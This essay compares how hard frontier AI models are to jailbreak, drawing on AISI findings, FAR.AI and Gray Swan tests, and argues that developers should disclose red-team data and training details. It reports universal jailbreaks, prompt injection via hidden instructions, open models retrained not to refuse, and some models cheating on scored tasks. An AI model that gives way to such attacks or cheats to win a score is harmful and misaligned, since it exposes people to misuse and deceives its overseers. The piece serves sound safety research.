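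The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacks companies' systems as a whole, including their filters. Its most recent broad comparison of developers' safeguards appears to be in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. Expert attackers look for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. They have found one for every system they have tested, so the report compares systems by how long the search takes.

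Attackers needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, but more than 7 hours for another leading system released six months later. They broke the earlier system with a publicly known jailbreak but had to invent a new one for the later system. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

AISI says such differences usually come from how much effort and money a company has put into building, testing and deploying its defences, and from which products it chooses to give the best ones. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

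A company can put its effort and money into more red-team prompts, a better training method or more filters, so effort doesn't compete with data or algorithms as an explanation. AISI says the improvement came after new safety-training techniques, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Its staff work with the companies and probably know more than outside researchers about what each has done, so their judgement deserves some weight. But the report doesn't name the developers in its comparisons, and it includes no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

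Comparing different kinds of request to the same model gives better evidence about the cause. AISI found that the same model can be much harder to break on biological misuse than on other harmful requests, taking 5 hours rather than 10 minutes according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025). The model's size and, presumably, its training algorithm are the same for both kinds of request, so neither can easily explain the thirtyfold difference.

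The likely causes of the difference are red-team data that cover biology better and filters aimed at biology. AISI notes that some monitoring systems cover only one kind of harm. It also suggests that a harm may be easier to defend against when the information involved has few innocent uses, because a developer can refuse more requests without annoying ordinary users. Testing the same model with the biology filters switched off would show how much of the difference comes from training.

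Open models are even easier to attack, by a factor of 15 according to Davies. Users can switch off the filters or retrain the model not to refuse, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. A comparison between an open and a closed model therefore partly reflects how the companies distribute their models.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Equal conditions make the ranking fairer, but the test covers each company's safeguards as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of red-team data from that of the training algorithm.

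A company's ranking can also depend on the kind of failure being tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model processes. The attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%, and most often against an open Nvidia model, at 94.3%. But on tasks where models could cheat to get a good score, another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the best model. Both Google results would be hard to explain by the company's overall approach to safety.

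### What developers would have to disclose

Researchers would need to know which filters and system prompts were active during a test to explain a difference between two companies' models. Meade and colleagues leave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their main analysis because they didn't know this, and because OpenAI might have patched the models against the attack without telling anyone. Ideally, companies would give testers access to their models without the filters.

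Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public tests with an adversarial one, and distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the company's interface. This distinction helps, but when the interface blocks a prompt, we can't tell what the model would have answered.

Researchers would also need to know how many prompts the red-team data contained, which harms and tactics they covered, how many harmless prompts were included with them, and which version of the model the attackers were trying to break. Developers should say whether the data included HarmBench or other public tests. They would also have to report the training algorithm's loss, the strength of the drift penalty, the source of the answers, the order of the training stages, any safety data or filtering in pretraining, and how many versions they trained before choosing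 one to release.

The company's policy at the time of the test also matters, since a model that gives general advice about a dangerous subject may be doing exactly what it was trained to do. The common rating scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November 2026 includes none of this. The draft rates how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do and how easy it is to find and use, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. These ratings are useful for deciding what to repair first, but not for finding out why one model resisted a jailbreak.

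Even if companies disclosed everything, researchers could compare only a handful of leading ones, and those that spend heavily on red-teaming probably spend heavily on filters and training methods too. No statistical method could reliably separate these causes with so few models. Companies would therefore have to publish results for pairs of models that differ in only one part of their safety training, as OpenAI partly did when it compared safe completions with refusal training. Ideally, they would also let outsiders develop attacks against both models.
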